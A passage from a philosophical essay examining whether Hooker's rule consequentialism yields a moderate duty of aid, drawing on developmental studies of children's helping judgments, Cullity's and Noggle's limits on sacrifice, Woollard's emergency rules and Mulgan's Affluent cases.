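Drawing on Tim Mulgan's work, Sauchelli concedes that changing a morality may require more than passing on beliefs. People may need to learn to imagine new moral possibilities and put them into practice, and they depend on others and on supportive institutions to do so. Sauchelli thinks this would be very costly only where the necessary concepts and institutions are missing, and that most liberal societies already have the educational practices they need. But he mainly has in mind making people less partial to the present generation over future ones. Parents could learn to care more about the climate their grandchildren will live in without becoming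 willing to give half their income to strangers. He also says in a footnote that he does not mean to deny the psychological difficulties of a demanding code.

Hooker says that the costs of instilling extreme impartiality would be enormous. Sauchelli's objection is best read as a challenge to Hooker's confidence in this claim. Sauchelli is right that nobody has shown the costs would be enormous, but his own examples don't show that they would be low either.

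### What young children think about helping strangers

In two studies reported in *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022) asked 1,140 participants from five societies, both adults and children aged about five to ten, whether people are obliged to help someone in need. Younger children generally answered that parents, friends and strangers all are. Older children and adults thought parents more obliged than friends, and friends more obliged than strangers. These distinctions were sharper in some cultures than in others. If children start out caring only about themselves and a few others, one might expect nearly the opposite, with children first thinking that people have duties only to family and friends, and learning later that strangers matter too.

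In *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) looked more closely at strangers, with 406 American adults and children aged five to nine. In the first of their two studies, an experimenter showed 108 children pairs of strangers. Some pairs lived within walking distance of each other, and others lived a plane ride apart. Some liked the same food, music and games, and others did not. The experimenter explained that people can help those far away by sending money, then asked whether one person "would have to" help the other if she needed help and the other could give it. The study also included 96 adults for comparison.

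Children of about six were more likely than adults or children of about eight to say that strangers had to help each other, and less likely to treat physical distance as relevant. When the people in a pair differed only in their tastes, adults thought they owed each other less, but children of both ages did not. The age difference disappeared in the second study, which divided people into explicit groups. Participants of all ages generally thought people had a stronger obligation to help members of their own group than to help outsiders.

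Partiality toward one's group appears early, at least when the groups have names, while some other kinds of partial judgment appear only later. In their review *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report that in several domains younger children are more likely than older ones to judge that distant others deserve help or protection. The common assumption that people begin by caring about their families and gradually extend their concern outward is therefore too simple.

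These findings fit poorly with Hooker's view, but they concern judgments about what other people must do. A child who says that one stranger has to help another gives up nothing by saying so. Marshall and Wilks deliberately left the kind of help unspecified, and they did not ask how much the helper would have to give up. A six-year-old could answer yes to every question and still refuse to share her lunch. Marshall and Wilks note that people's behavior and emotions often fail to match their moral judgments, and that younger children may simply apply a general rule that helping is obligatory, which they later learn to qualify.

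Still, the findings bear on the cost of instilling a rule of aid, because part of internalizing such a rule is believing that one owes help to strangers. If five-year-olds already believe this, teachers don't have to instil the belief, although they may have to stop it from fading. How hard that is depends on why it fades. Children may learn from adults that strangers are owed less. They would not learn this in a society where nearly all adults accepted the demanding code, so the belief might survive there at little cost. Alternatively, as children grow, they may come to understand how much need there is and how much they would have to give up to meet it. Every generation would then rediscover the reasons for a narrower duty, whatever its teachers said. The differences between cultures suggest that learning has some effect, but they don't rule out the second explanation.

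The findings may also help Hooker. His argument would fail if nearly all the difficulty lay in getting children to accept any duty to strangers, and a more demanding duty were little harder to teach. This is less likely when children accept some duty to strangers from the start. The difficulty would come later, when the duty starts to require real sacrifices, which fits the idea that teaching it is easy at first and gets harder as it demands more.

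Evidence about what children do is harder to compare with a rule of aid. Aime, Broesch and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*, observed nineteen children in rural villages in Vanuatu. The children helped an experimenter more often when her intentions were clear than when they were ambiguous, which suggests that they recognised what she was trying to do and helped without being asked. Children this young are evidently interested in more than their own gratification. But the sample is very small, and helping an adult in the same room requires little sacrifice.

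A moral code that requires more help may have a further cost, because it may make helping less enjoyable. PsyPost's *Being asked to help dampens the joy of doing good* describes research by Anneliese Skrobanek and colleagues with 686 children in Germany, the United States, Japan, India and Ecuador. The children thought that people enjoy helping less when someone has asked them to do it. The same may be true when a rule requires the help, but the comparison is uncertain. A request comes from someone else, while a person who has internalized a rule may feel that she is doing what she wants.

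### People who already give a great deal

Some adults pledge a tenth or more of their income to charity for life, and a few give a kidney to a stranger. So people can make large sacrifices for strangers, and Hooker doesn't deny it.

Such people are poor evidence about what it would cost to make nearly everyone like them, because they chose to do these things. Most had an ordinary moral education, so their example doesn't show what a society would have to do to produce the same motives in others. They are also probably the people who found these motives easiest to acquire. People who abandon a pledge, or keep it but regret it, might reveal more about the cost. A pledge is also a better test than a kidney donation, because it requires a new sacrifice every year, as a rule of aid does.

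People who give a great deal to strangers could tell us something about Sidgwick's choice. If they love their families as deeply as anyone else does, then at least some people can combine strong attachments with a very demanding commitment to strangers. If they are cooler toward those close to them, this would support Sidgwick, although they may have been that way before they started giving.

Studies show that ordinary people's sense of duty varies between societies. Marshall and Wilks describe a survey in which Jonathan Baron and Joan Miller asked university students in India and the United States about their responsibility to donate bone marrow. The Indian students felt more responsible whether the patient was a cousin, a stranger in the same town or a stranger on the other side of the world. Perhaps an ordinary upbringing can produce a stronger sense of duty in one place than in another,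 at no obvious extra cost. But both groups felt less responsible for the distant stranger than for the one in their own town, and the survey recorded what students thought they should do, not whether they donated.

### How large is the cost?

Hooker's premise is most secure for the most demanding rules. Getting 90% of a generation to give up anything that would help someone else slightly more than it helps them would surely be costly, since it would frustrate strong wishes and attachments that nearly everyone has. It is also reasonable to think that the cost rises as rules become more demanding, because larger sacrifices conflict with more of what people care about. For mild rules, the cost may be close to zero, or even negative if Sidgwick is right about the unhappiness of selfish people.

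The size of the cost in between is almost entirely unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to bring up similar groups of children under rules that differed only in how much they required, and follow them into adulthood. They would need to record how many accepted each rule, how much they gave, how much guilt and distress they felt, and how close they remained to family and friends. None of the studies here comes close to this. The developmental studies measure opinions about helping at a single age, and lifelong givers are a self-selected group.

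This uncertainty can affect which code ranks best. In Hooker's comparison of Code A and Code B, a small change in the cost of teaching would reverse the ranking, and nobody can estimate the cost that precisely.

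## The rule that results: a limit on sacrifice added up over a lifetime

Nobody knows exactly what a demanding rule would cost to teach, so Hooker cannot calculate how much the ideal code requires people to give, and the rule he proposes contains no figure. *Rule‐Consequentialism and Doing Good for the World* (2000), a chapter of *Ideal Code, Real World*, sets out a duty to help "those in greater need," above all the people who are worst off. The duty applies "over time," and it holds even when a person's sacrifices "add up to a significant cost." Hooker says this cost should be assessed "aggregatively, not iteratively," which means adding up an agent's sacrifices rather than judging each one separately.

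The words "over time" suggest that the rule concerns a person's conduct over her whole life, so she need not help on every occasion. "Those in greater need" is a broad group, and Hooker later made it broader. Hooker and Fletcher admit that he had treated two aims as one, doing good for others and helping the needy. They combine these in a rule to do good for others, with some priority for those who are worse off. Under their version, the fact that an act would benefit others more also counts in its favor, so a woman with $1,000 to give has a reason to choose the charity that would do the most good with it.

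The phrase about significant cost means that a person can't stop giving as soon as it begins to hurt, but taken literally it sets no maximum. Hooker supplies one in a remark that Noggle (2009) quotes in *Give Till It Hurts?*, saying that people who have reached the threshold of significant cost need not go beyond it, even to save lives. Only costs to the person who helps count toward the threshold, so an agent that gave up nothing by helping would never reach it. The same limit applies to the disaster clause, the rule in Hooker's code that requires preventing disasters even when this means breaking other rules. Starvation is a disaster, so an unlimited clause would again require all the giving that the limit on aid had made optional.

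### Two ways of counting the cost

Hooker takes the distinction between aggregative and iterative cost from Cullity's *Moral character and the iteration problem* (1995). Cullity begins with someone who can't be bothered to take a few minutes to save the life of a person dying in front of her, which is callous if anything is. He then imagines that she faces an enormous number of dying people, each of whom she could save in a few minutes.

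One view, the iterative view, is that her situation is the original case repeated many times. On this view, she must save the next person unless that one rescue would require a sacrifice great enough to justify abandoning a lone dying person. Her earlier rescues matter only if they have left her so short of time that even a few more minutes would be a great loss. She may say that she would like to help but has her own life to live. Nobody would accept this excuse from someone with only one person to save, and on the iterative view it is no better in her case.

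On the aggregative view, she considers the need as a whole and asks how much she can reasonably sacrifice in response to it. Once her sacrifices add up to that amount, she may refuse to save another person, even if saving them would take only a few minutes. Cullity thinks our intuitions favor this view, which he treats as evidence for it but not proof.

Cullity was asking when a refusal to help is callous, while Hooker is asking when it is wrong. Cullity thinks callousness depends partly on the agent's reason for refusing. Suppose a racist who has already sacrificed enough lets the next person die because that person is black. She is still callous, because she isn't acting on the belief that she has done enough. Hooker's limit depends only on the size of the sacrifice, so his code would need another rule to make her refusal wrong.

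Another way to limit the demands of aid is to let people give extra weight to their own interests each time they decide whether to help. Samuel Scheffler made a well-known proposal of this kind, which Noggle criticizes by calculating how large the weight would have to be. Suppose learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to someone as her own eyesight, and the lessons cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money could save the sight of 2,500 people. To justify taking the lessons, she would have to count her own interests 10,000 times as heavily as other people's (2,500 divided by 0.25). That weight would also let her refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a fire about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car.

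If a person could give her own interests enough extra weight to protect her from an endless series of requests for help, she could also refuse almost any single request. Counting past sacrifices avoids this problem, because someone who has given very little can't use the limit as an excuse.

### A long series of cheap rescues

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman takes home $40,000 a year for 40 years, or $1.6 million in all. She can save a life for $200 whenever she likes, and there are always more people to save. Giving up $200 is a minor loss to her if she still has at least $10,000 a year to live on, but a great loss otherwise. Suppose also that $160,000 would be a significant sacrifice over her lifetime.

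If we count her sacrifices iteratively, she must keep paying for rescues each year until she is down to $10,000. That means 150 rescues a year and 6,000 over her career, at a total cost of $1.2 million. If we count them aggregatively, she must pay for only 800 rescues over her career. Both methods require the first 800 rescues, but only the iterative one requires the next 5,200, although each of these also costs her $200 and saves one life.

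The lifetime total doesn't determine when she must give, so she also needs a plan for her giving to know what she must do this year. If she gave $30,000 a year from the start of her career, she would reach the limit after five years and four months and could keep everything she earned from then on. If she spread her giving evenly, she would pay for 20 rescues a year and reach the limit at retirement. The words "over time" seem to favor spreading, but that plan would let her refuse to save someone for $200 after the twentieth rescue of her first year, when she is still $156,000 short of the limit.

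### Why the limit is not a percentage or a fair share

In this example the limit is a tenth of the woman's income, but Hooker's rule limits sacrifice and does not set a percentage. The same percentage can mean very different sacrifices. Giving a tenth would leave someone who earns $15,000 with $13,500, and perhaps unable to pay the rent, while someone who earns $1 million would still have $900,000.

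A limit set as a percentage of income would also leave out sacrifices other than money. Hooker and Fletcher imagine a society in which only 60% of people accept good moral rules, and a woman there who could improve her neighbors' moral beliefs by proselytizing. If this would benefit others and she can't find a better way to help them, Hooker's rule requires her to do it as long as it doesn't push her past the limit. Her sacrifice might consist entirely of spending time and putting up with her neighbors' annoyance.

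Hooker's rule can also require people to do more than their fair share. Liam Murphy has argued that each person owes only as much as would be best if everyone did their part, so nobody should have to give more because others give less than they should. Noggle retells Richard Arneson's counterexample, in which a hundred people are drowning while Mel and ninety-nine others stand next to a hundred life preservers. If nobody else will help, Mel has done her fair share once she has thrown one. Most people would say she has to throw more. Hooker's rule also requires her to, because throwing all hundred would take her a few minutes, which is far short of a significant sacrifice unless she has already given a great deal.

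### The vagueness of "significant"

Hooker and Fletcher admit that "significant" is vague. They don't see how to avoid this, partly because a more precise rule would not cover a wide enough range of situations. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, gives another reason for the vagueness, based on internalization costs. Her argument concerns the disaster clause, but it also applies to the limit on aid.

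Woollard is responding to a puzzle from Leonard Kahn. A demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie. John should obviously lie, but if the number of victims falls one at a time, is there an exact point at which he should no longer lie? Woollard thinks one victim would be enough to justify an ordinary lie, so the puzzle needs a worse act, such as cutting off someone's finger. Kahn thinks that rule consequentialism draws a precise line in such cases. Woollard replies that a code with a precise line would be very hard to internalize, because people would have to see a massive moral difference between two almost identical cases. It would be similarly hard to teach children that pain on a Tuesday matters less than pain on other days, unless someone could explain what was special about Tuesdays.

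By the same reasoning, it would be hard to teach the woman that she must pay for the 800th rescue but not the 801st. Woollard suggests that a code can handle hard cases through the attitudes it includes, since Hooker's ideal code covers guilt and blame as well as conduct. If the woman stopped at $150,000, it might be a mistake to blame her, but she might still have to feel some regret.

Woollard acknowledges that precise rules are sometimes worth having. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour helps drivers avoid going dangerously fast and makes punishment fairer. She sees no similar advantage in a precise rule about torture, because few people ever have to decide whether to torture someone. But people decide every month whether to give, and they are tempted to underestimate what they owe. In these respects giving is more like driving, so Woollard's reasoning may support a precise rule of aid.

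### Would a lifetime limit be worth teaching?

If Hooker's argument from internalization costs succeeds, it shows that the ideal code limits how much people must sacrifice, but not that the limit has to be a lifetime total. If the woman gave a tenth of her income every year, she would also give $160,000 over her career. Teaching her to do so would have to overcome much the same desires as teaching her to follow Hooker's rule.

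A lifetime total is probably harder to learn and apply than a flat rate, which would require only one calculation a year. She would have to remember what she had given over several decades, and compare the money she gave at thirty with the evenings she gave up at fifty. She might also exaggerate her past sacrifices whenever a new appeal arrived. Hooker and Fletcher raise this kind of difficulty against Michael Ridge's theory, pointing out that a code with a separate rule for every level of social acceptance would be very hard to learn and remember. Hooker's own rule is much simpler than such a code, but it too has to be compared with alternatives that are simpler still.

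In the invented example, a rule that requires people to give away 10% of their income had benefits of 60 and teaching costs of 12, for a value of 48. If Hooker's rule cost 15 to teach because it is more complicated, its benefits would have to exceed 63 for it to have a higher value. They might, since the rule requires more of the rich and less of the poor, and covers time as well as money. Nobody has made the comparison, and either rule could have the higher value.

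Perhaps people could learn a rough version of the rule, which is to help often and ease off after having sacrificed a lot, without keeping a running total. This would be easier to teach, but people would have to judge for themselves when they had done enough. Selfish people would decide that early, while very conscientious people might never feel they had done enough. If they felt guilty all their lives, Hooker would have to count their distress against the rule.

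### Alice and the drowning child

Noggle raises an objection to every theory that caps aid. In the example, Alice has already made all the sacrifices the theory requires when she walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Pulling the child out would only muddy her clothes. According to the theory, she may leave the child to drown and still congratulate herself on her beneficence.

Hooker concedes that his limit can seem "counterintuitively mean," and borrows a phrase from Thomas Gray's elegy to ask how anyone could be allowed to "shut the gates of mercy on mankind." But he cannot see how morality could limit self-sacrifice unless at some point people may refuse to make any more, an argument he repeated in his 2020 essay. Woollard, who presses Noggle's objection, thinks he is mistaken. The dispute matters to Hooker because the conviction that Alice must save the child is probably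 firmer than any conviction about how much to give to charity, and his theory has to fit both.

In later work, Cullity defended his own cap by pointing out that someone in Alice's position could save the child and subtract the cost of the ruined clothes from next month's donation. Noggle replies that this assumes she is still donating in installments. She might instead have given away a large inheritance all at once, worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years, or suffered permanent injuries as a firefighter while rescuing children from a burning school bus. In any of these cases, she might have no future donations from which to subtract the cost.

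Hooker could appeal instead to the vagueness of the limit. Muddy clothes are too small a loss to make an insignificant total significant, so Alice has no excuse if she is only near the limit. But this reply doesn't cover the firefighter, who is far beyond the limit. And if a small loss never makes the difference, Alice would have no excuse at any later pond either, so small losses would never add up to the limit.

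A better reply for Hooker is that, by his own test, the ideal code probably requires people always to save a life nearby when they can do so with little sacrifice, even after they have reached the lifetime limit. Without this exemption, children would have to learn to save drowning strangers, but also to feel free to walk past them after giving enough. Most people could not easily turn off their concern for a child dying in front of them, and training them to do so might make them less reliable rescuers in general. A rule with the exemption would be simpler to teach, and it would add almost nothing to what most people give up over a lifetime, because they rarely if ever see a child drowning. Hooker would have to give up an absolute cap, but he could keep the limit on donations to distant strangers.

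### Separate rules for emergencies

Woollard also thinks that the ideal code should treat emergencies separately, and uses a case from Peter Unger to show that some emergencies require very large sacrifices. Bob, a seventy-year-old engineer, is about to retire. He has put all his savings, apart from a $3,000 emergency fund, into a Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway trolley is heading toward a trapped child. Bob can divert it onto a side track, but it will then destroy his car and leave him struggling to make ends meet for the remaining 15 to 20 years of his life. Woollard thinks most people would say that Bob must save the child, but would not say that people must give their life savings to famine relief.

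This is a problem for a single limit even if Bob has never given anything before. If the limit is high enough to require him to give up his savings, it also requires others to give theirs to famine relief. If it is lower, it allows him to let the child die. Hooker could insist that Bob may keep his car, but his theory would then conflict with another strong conviction, that Bob must save the child.

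Woollard proposes a duty to contribute regularly in response to ongoing need and a duty to make substantial sacrifices when personally involved in a crisis. Personal involvement depends on how close someone is to the victim, whether they have met, and whether anyone else could help. In Bob's case, she adds that the car is part of the problem, because if it were not on the side track, he would have no reason not to divert the trolley. She allows that someone who faced one emergency after another could eventually argue that she had sacrificed enough.

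It is hard to explain why a rule should treat these cases so differently without relying on arbitrary distinctions. A child's life matters no less because the child is far away. If people would find it hard to accept that pain on Tuesdays is special, they might also find it hard to accept that distance is. Woollard answers that a code has to pick out a limited number of cases that call for large sacrifices. In her view, features such as nearness don't matter in themselves, but they suit this purpose because they already make a victim's need more noticeable to the person who could help. Teaching people to respond to them would therefore work with their natural tendencies. This is plausible for a child drowning a few feet away, though the answers six-year-olds gave Marshall and Wilks suggest that people may partly learn to give distant people's needs less weight.

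Noggle would do without a limit. He thinks each person must make the welfare of others one of the central projects of her life, as important as her other deepest commitments. Someone devoted to restoring an old house doesn't spend every spare dollar on it, but we would doubt her devotion if she had plenty of money and never worked on the house. Similarly, Alice can turn down many appeals after giving a great deal, but she can't leave the child to drown and still claim to care about other people's welfare. Noggle suggests that a moderately affluent person might have to give something like the traditional tithe, and a rich person much more.

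Hooker objects that views of this type don't tell people how much to give and may let them give too little. He could also ask what Noggle's view would cost to teach. Noggle says one could plausibly argue that its widespread acceptance would have results as good as a capped principle's, but he doesn't estimate the cost of getting people to accept it. Getting 90% of people to make the welfare of strangers a central project in their lives might be very costly, even if each could decide how to pursue it.

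Hooker's limit already has one exception. He accepts that morality can require extreme self-sacrifice when nothing else would secure a good "on the order of the saving of a significant proportion of humanity." Someone who had reached the limit might still have to give up her life to stop a plague that would kill a tenth of the world's population. The exception doesn't cover Alice, who could save only one child, though the sacrifice would be trivial.

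It also leaves a large gap. A city of a million people contains about one in 8,000 of the people now alive, which is hardly a significant proportion. If this is the only exception, someone who had reached the limit would not have to save the city, even if doing so took only a small sacrifice. Hooker could let the limit rise with the number of lives at stake, but he would then have to explain why it doesn't also rise for the woman who could save 6,000 people over her career, at $200 each.

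## Whether the balance falls at a moderate level: Carson and Mulgan

If the cost of teaching a rule rises steeply with the sacrifice it requires, the ideal code will limit aid somewhere, but the limit could be almost anywhere, from just short of everything people have to almost nothing. Hooker wants a level in between. Driver cites his assurance that the threshold leaves people room for personal projects and deep relationships. Since he first published the theory, philosophers have disputed whether his comparison of codes leads to such a level.

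### Ten percent from everyone

In *Rule Consequentialism* (1990), Hooker compared sets of desires and dispositions by asking what would happen if everyone had them. Mulgan retells the paper's argument about famine in his Oxford thesis, *The Demands of Consequentialism* (1994). If every relatively well-off person gave a fairly small part of their income, perhaps 10%, to famine relief, there should be enough to feed the world. Most people would find it hard to give that much, but it doesn't seem unreasonable to ask. So rule consequentialism appears to escape the demandingness objection.

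As Mulgan reports it, this argument does not rely on the cost of teaching. The level is moderate because the need runs out once everyone gives. Someone could accept the argument and still think that children will learn any rule of aid, however strict, without difficulty.

Thomas Carson responded in *A Note on Hooker's Rule Consequentialism* (1991), and Hooker answered him the same year in *Rule-Consequentialism and Demandingness*. As its title indicates, the issue was how much the theory asks of people. The argument about famine leaves plenty of room for doubt about how much that is. Ten percent might be too low even if everyone gives, and a figure that assumes everyone gives might be a poor guide for people whose neighbors give nothing. Mulgan pursued both doubts at length.

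### Mulgan's cases

Mulgan's main character, Affluent, lives in a rich country and already gives significant amounts to charity. She can afford either a donation to an aid organization or music lessons for her children, but not both. She buys the lessons, knowing that the money would have done far more good as a donation.

Mulgan grants Hooker that 10% is a reasonable demand, and supposes that it is the best level when 50 million people are starving. He then varies the number of people who need help and, in separate cases, the number who could give it.

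| Case | What Affluent learns | Share of income she owes |
|---|---|---|
| Few Poor | 1 million people are starving | 0.2% |
| Medium Poor | 50 million people are starving | 10% |
| Many Poor | 2,500 million people are starving | nearly all |
| Few Rich | 1 million people live in rich countries | nearly all |
| Medium Rich | 50 million people live in rich countries | 10% |
| Many Rich | 2,500 million people live in rich countries | 0.2% |

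The figures come from dividing the total cost of ending the famine by the number of people who can pay. One million is a fiftieth of 50 million, so in Few Poor each person owes a fiftieth of 10%, or 0.2%. In Many Poor the need is fifty times as great as in Medium Poor, so in strict proportion each person would owe 500% of her income. Even if people gave everything they had, most of the starving would still go without help.

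In all these cases, the famine is far too big for Affluent to reduce it more than slightly, and a given donation from her does about the same amount of good. Mulgan finds it strange that she would have to study the latest World Bank report to know whether she owes a five-hundredth of her income or almost all of it. He thinks that if 10% is about right when 50 million people are starving, something like 10% is also about right when 1 million or 2,500 million are.

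So he objects that the theory requires too little of her in some cases and too much in others, and that it is often impossible to say what the theory requires. Some economists blame famine on a sudden fall in the food supply, and others on overpopulation. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argue that it depends mainly on local conditions, such as political institutions and relief programs. According to the philosopher George Lucas, if they are right, the best response is for local governments to provide an economic safety net, with money from rich countries. People in rich countries might then do their part by paying their taxes and voting for governments with good aid programs, which would require hardly any sacrifice, and much less than 10%. Affluent would have to settle a dispute in economics to find out what she owes, even though her donation would do the same good whichever side was right.

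### Teaching costs as a reply

Hooker answered in 1994 that the ideal code can contain only rules that people can teach at an acceptable cost. Nobody could effectively teach a rule that required Affluent to give away virtually all her income, so the theory will not demand this even in Many Poor. The cost of teaching now limits what the theory demands, as the end of the famine did in his 1990 argument.

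Mulgan replies that in Many Poor the benefits of a demanding morality would be immense and would presumably outweigh the social and psychological costs of teaching it, if people could teach it at all. The code might not require Affluent to give everything, but it would probably require far more than 10%.

To see how strong this reply is, suppose again that rules requiring 1%, 10% and 50% of income cost 2, 12 and 70 units to teach. In Medium Poor, their benefits might be 10, 100 and 90, because giving 10% ends the famine and giving more would harm the givers more than it helped others. After subtracting the teaching costs, the rules are worth 8, 88 and 20, so the 10% rule is best. In Many Poor, the need does not run out, and the benefits might be 10, 100 and 500. The rules are then worth 8, 88 and 430, so the 50% rule is best. For the 10% rule to be best in Many Poor, the 50% rule would have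 to cost more than 412 units to teach, about six times the 70 units assumed here.

The teaching costs are the same in both worlds and rise steeply in both. They keep the level down in Medium Poor only because extra money would do little more good there.

Mulgan adds that teaching costs don't help with the cases where the theory seems too lenient. Anyone could teach people to give 0.2%, so the cost of teaching is no reason to reject such a rule in Few Poor. Hooker might say that the ideal code always includes some basic benevolence, which children acquire at almost no cost. Mulgan asks whether this benevolence would lead Affluent to give about 10%. If it wouldn't, the theory still requires too little of her in Few Poor. If it would, Hooker has to say that a duty to give 10% costs almost nothing to teach, while a duty that is not much stricter costs too much. There is no evidence that the cost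 of teaching rises so suddenly.

Hooker (1998) replied to Mulgan in *Rule-Consequentialism and Obligations Toward the Needy*. He argued that rule-consequentialism can support two common beliefs, that morality requires us to help the desperately needy and that it does not require enormous sacrifices for people we have no special connection to. The rule he published two years later, in *Ideal Code, Real World*, has an advantage over the 10% rule of 1990 because it limits a person's total sacrifice instead of fixing her share of what everyone should give.

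This deals with Few Poor. If others won't help, Affluent can't stop at 0.2% of her income, because she is still well short of a significant sacrifice and people are still starving. The same threshold would apply to her in Medium Poor and Many Poor, so she would owe about the same in all three cases, as Mulgan thought she should. But Hooker can use a single threshold only if the same one would be best in all three worlds, and judging by the invented numbers, the best one would be much higher in Many Poor.

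Mulgan repeated his objection in a 2001 book with the same title as his thesis. Reviewing the book in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Kumar finds two complaints in it. One is that people should not need detailed, specialized knowledge of economics and population to find out what they owe. The other is that people can't plan their lives if their duties depend too closely on the state of the world. They could only plan to be ready for whatever duty turned out to require.

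A limit on lifetime sacrifice makes planning easier, since Affluent would know roughly the most she could have to give up. The need to teach the code also makes the limit more stable, because a generation learns its morality in childhood and nobody can teach it a new one each time a famine starts or ends. The limit therefore has to suit the whole range of conditions that a generation might face, and it can't jump from 0.2% to nearly everything during Affluent's life. Hooker can reasonably claim that his theory gives more stable answers than Mulgan's cases suggest. But a stable limit could still be very high if the need that people can expect to face is great.

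### How much good would a stricter rule do?

The benefits to the very poor could be so large that a much more demanding rule would be best even after subtracting the cost of teaching it. The woman in the earlier example can save a life for $200 and reaches her limit after giving away $160,000. Doubling that limit would save another 800 people. If one child in five grows up rich enough to give this much, a society would save 800 more people for every five children it taught the stricter rule, or 160 per child.

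For the lower limit to be better, teaching each child the stricter rule would have to do additional harm about as bad as 160 deaths. She would also lose money, but only $4,000 a year while living comfortably. Even if saving a life cost $20,000, the stricter rule would save 1.6 lives for each child who learned it. Guilt and strained family ties are serious losses, but few people would say that a somewhat stricter upbringing is worse for a child than death. At either price, the costs of teaching the stricter rule could not justify a limit of $160,000.

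Hooker can reply that rescues would not stay this cheap. If nearly everyone who could afford it gave $160,000 over a lifetime, as his comparison assumes, the cheap rescues would soon be gone, and a further $160,000 would achieve much less. This is a good reply, but it relies on the need running out, as his 1990 argument did. Teaching costs then have to outweigh only the benefits that remain.

Mulgan thinks that further giving would still bring considerable benefits. Suppose that 10% of rich countries' wealth would lift everyone just above the poverty line. Millions of people would still be close to poverty, and the rich would be almost as rich as before, so a further transfer would help the recipients more than it hurt the givers. The best level might then be much higher than 10%, unless giving more would have other bad effects.

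One such effect would be that people work less if they can't keep what they earn. Mulgan answers with a story about Shareland, a country with private firms and markets much like ours. Every month, everyone honestly reports their income to a central office, which publishes the average. Those who earned more than the average hand over the difference, and the office uses it to top up the incomes of those who earned less. Sharelanders keep working hard because they want incomes to be equal, so production does not fall.

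Mulgan admits that real people would cheat. But rule consequentialists are asking how selfless a moral code should make people, so they can't reject Shareland merely because its inhabitants are more selfless than we are. They need the stronger claim that people could not become that selfless, or that making them so would do more harm than good. Mulgan takes this claim seriously, and proposes to weaken the system step by step until it is realistic. The office might redistribute less and check people's reports. Eventually the system would resemble the taxes and benefits of a modern welfare state, which people can evidently tolerate. Tax rates in many rich countries are far above 10% and don't seem to destroy the incentive to work, so he thinks Hooker's figure looks rather low. He notes that Hooker might mean 10% on top of existing taxes, but doubts that even the combined burden would be crippling.

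The comparison with taxes doesn't show what a demanding conscience would cost to teach, because a government can collect a third of someone's income without persuading her that she has any duty to give it. But taxes do suggest that people can give up much more than 10% and still have projects, friends and families. If the ideal code requires less than that, the reason must be the difficulty of teaching people to give, since living without the money is evidently bearable.

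### When few people give

Even if 10% were the right level in a world where everyone gives, it might not be the right level for Affluent, who lives in a world where most people don't. Mulgan lists four rules that would lead everyone in an ideal society to give 10%:

- **Rule A:** Give 10%, whatever other people do.
- **Rule B:** Give 10% if enough other people do, and otherwise give nothing, since your gift would not be enough to end poverty.
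- **Rule C:** Give 10% if enough other people do, and otherwise give more, since there is more suffering left for you to relieve.
- **Rule D:** Follow the best rules for everyone if enough other people follow them, and otherwise do as much good as you can.

People in the ideal society would behave the same way under each of these rules, but in Affluent's world, Rule A requires 10%, Rule B requires nothing, and Rule D requires as much as act consequentialism does.

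Mulgan thinks that Hooker's argument about famine assumes Rule A, but that the ideal code would probably be more flexible. Rules that ignore what other people do can be disastrous. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left. A Swede who decided that everyone should drive on the right, and began doing so alone, would soon have caused a crash. Rule consequentialists therefore allow people to depart from the usual rule when following it would be disastrous because others don't. But if every failure to do the most good counts as a disaster, this exception leads to Rule D. Hooker's rule of aid is a version of Rule C with a limit on total sacrifice, and he needs a reason why the ideal code would contain this limit.

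The cost of teaching a duty to help others seems to provide a reason to limit it. Sauchelli attributes to Hooker the view that an unlimited duty to prevent disaster would be extremely costly to internalize, perhaps enough to outweigh the benefits of including it in the code. It is less clear that the cost would be high in the society Hooker imagines. If 90% of people there accept the code, they will seldom be in a situation where almost nobody else helps. Children might easily accept a duty to give up nearly everything in circumstances they never expect to meet. But they might not, because a person who would really give up that much has to be less attached to her possessions and plans all the time.

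The benefits of an unlimited duty would also be small in that society, because it would so rarely apply. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a generation will face conditions in which few people help, and that Rule D would then do 500 units more good than Hooker's rule. This adds only 0.5 to the expected value of Rule D. If the cost of teaching Rule D is 1 unit higher, Hooker's rule is better by 0.5. If the cost is only 0.2 higher, Rule D is better by 0.3. The choice between the rules therefore depends on which of two very small quantities is larger, and nobody can measure either. Yet in our world, where few people give much, that choice determines whether a woman on an average salary may keep a good part of it or must give nearly all of it away.

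Mulgan has a related worry about people from an ideal society. Few of them would ever meet a beggar, so they might be disposed to help anyone in need as much as they can. This would hardly affect their lives, but in a city full of beggars it would leave someone with no time or money for anything else. Since complicated rules are harder to learn, people will have detailed rules for common situations and crude ones for rare situations, and poverty would be rare in an ideal society. The crudest rule might be to help whenever you can, in which case the cost of teaching would favor a rule without a limit.

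### Changing the acceptance rate

How much the code requires of Affluent therefore depends heavily on how many people Hooker assumes will accept it. In a 1994 version of his theory, he left out of the calculation anyone whose acceptance of the code would be inconsistent with the problem under discussion, so that the code would include rules for dealing with wrongdoers. For example, if soldiers who did not accept good rules have burned the crops, people need a rule about what to do.

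Mulgan applied this to a famine that continues because rich countries ignore it. The people who ignore it would have to be left out too, since there would be no famine if they had accepted good rules about aid. Only the few who already give a great deal would remain, and the rule would have to set how much each of them should give to meet the whole need. That amount would be far more than 10%, and close to what act consequentialism requires.

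A fixed rate of 90% avoids this problem. The calculation includes some people who refuse to help, but never more than one in ten, however many actually refuse. Michael Ridge, who would average over all rates instead, objected in 2006 that rules chosen at a fixed rate may be badly suited to societies where fewer people accept them. He expects his own theory to select rules that take into account whether virtually everyone, most people, a bare majority or virtually nobody accepts good rules.

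Hooker and Fletcher work out what this would probably mean for aid. When virtually everyone accepts good rules, people would have to do at least a little for strangers who are worse off. They would have to do somewhat more when most people accept the rules, and a considerable amount when a medium percentage do. When virtually no one does, they would have to do an enormous amount, even at huge personal sacrifice.

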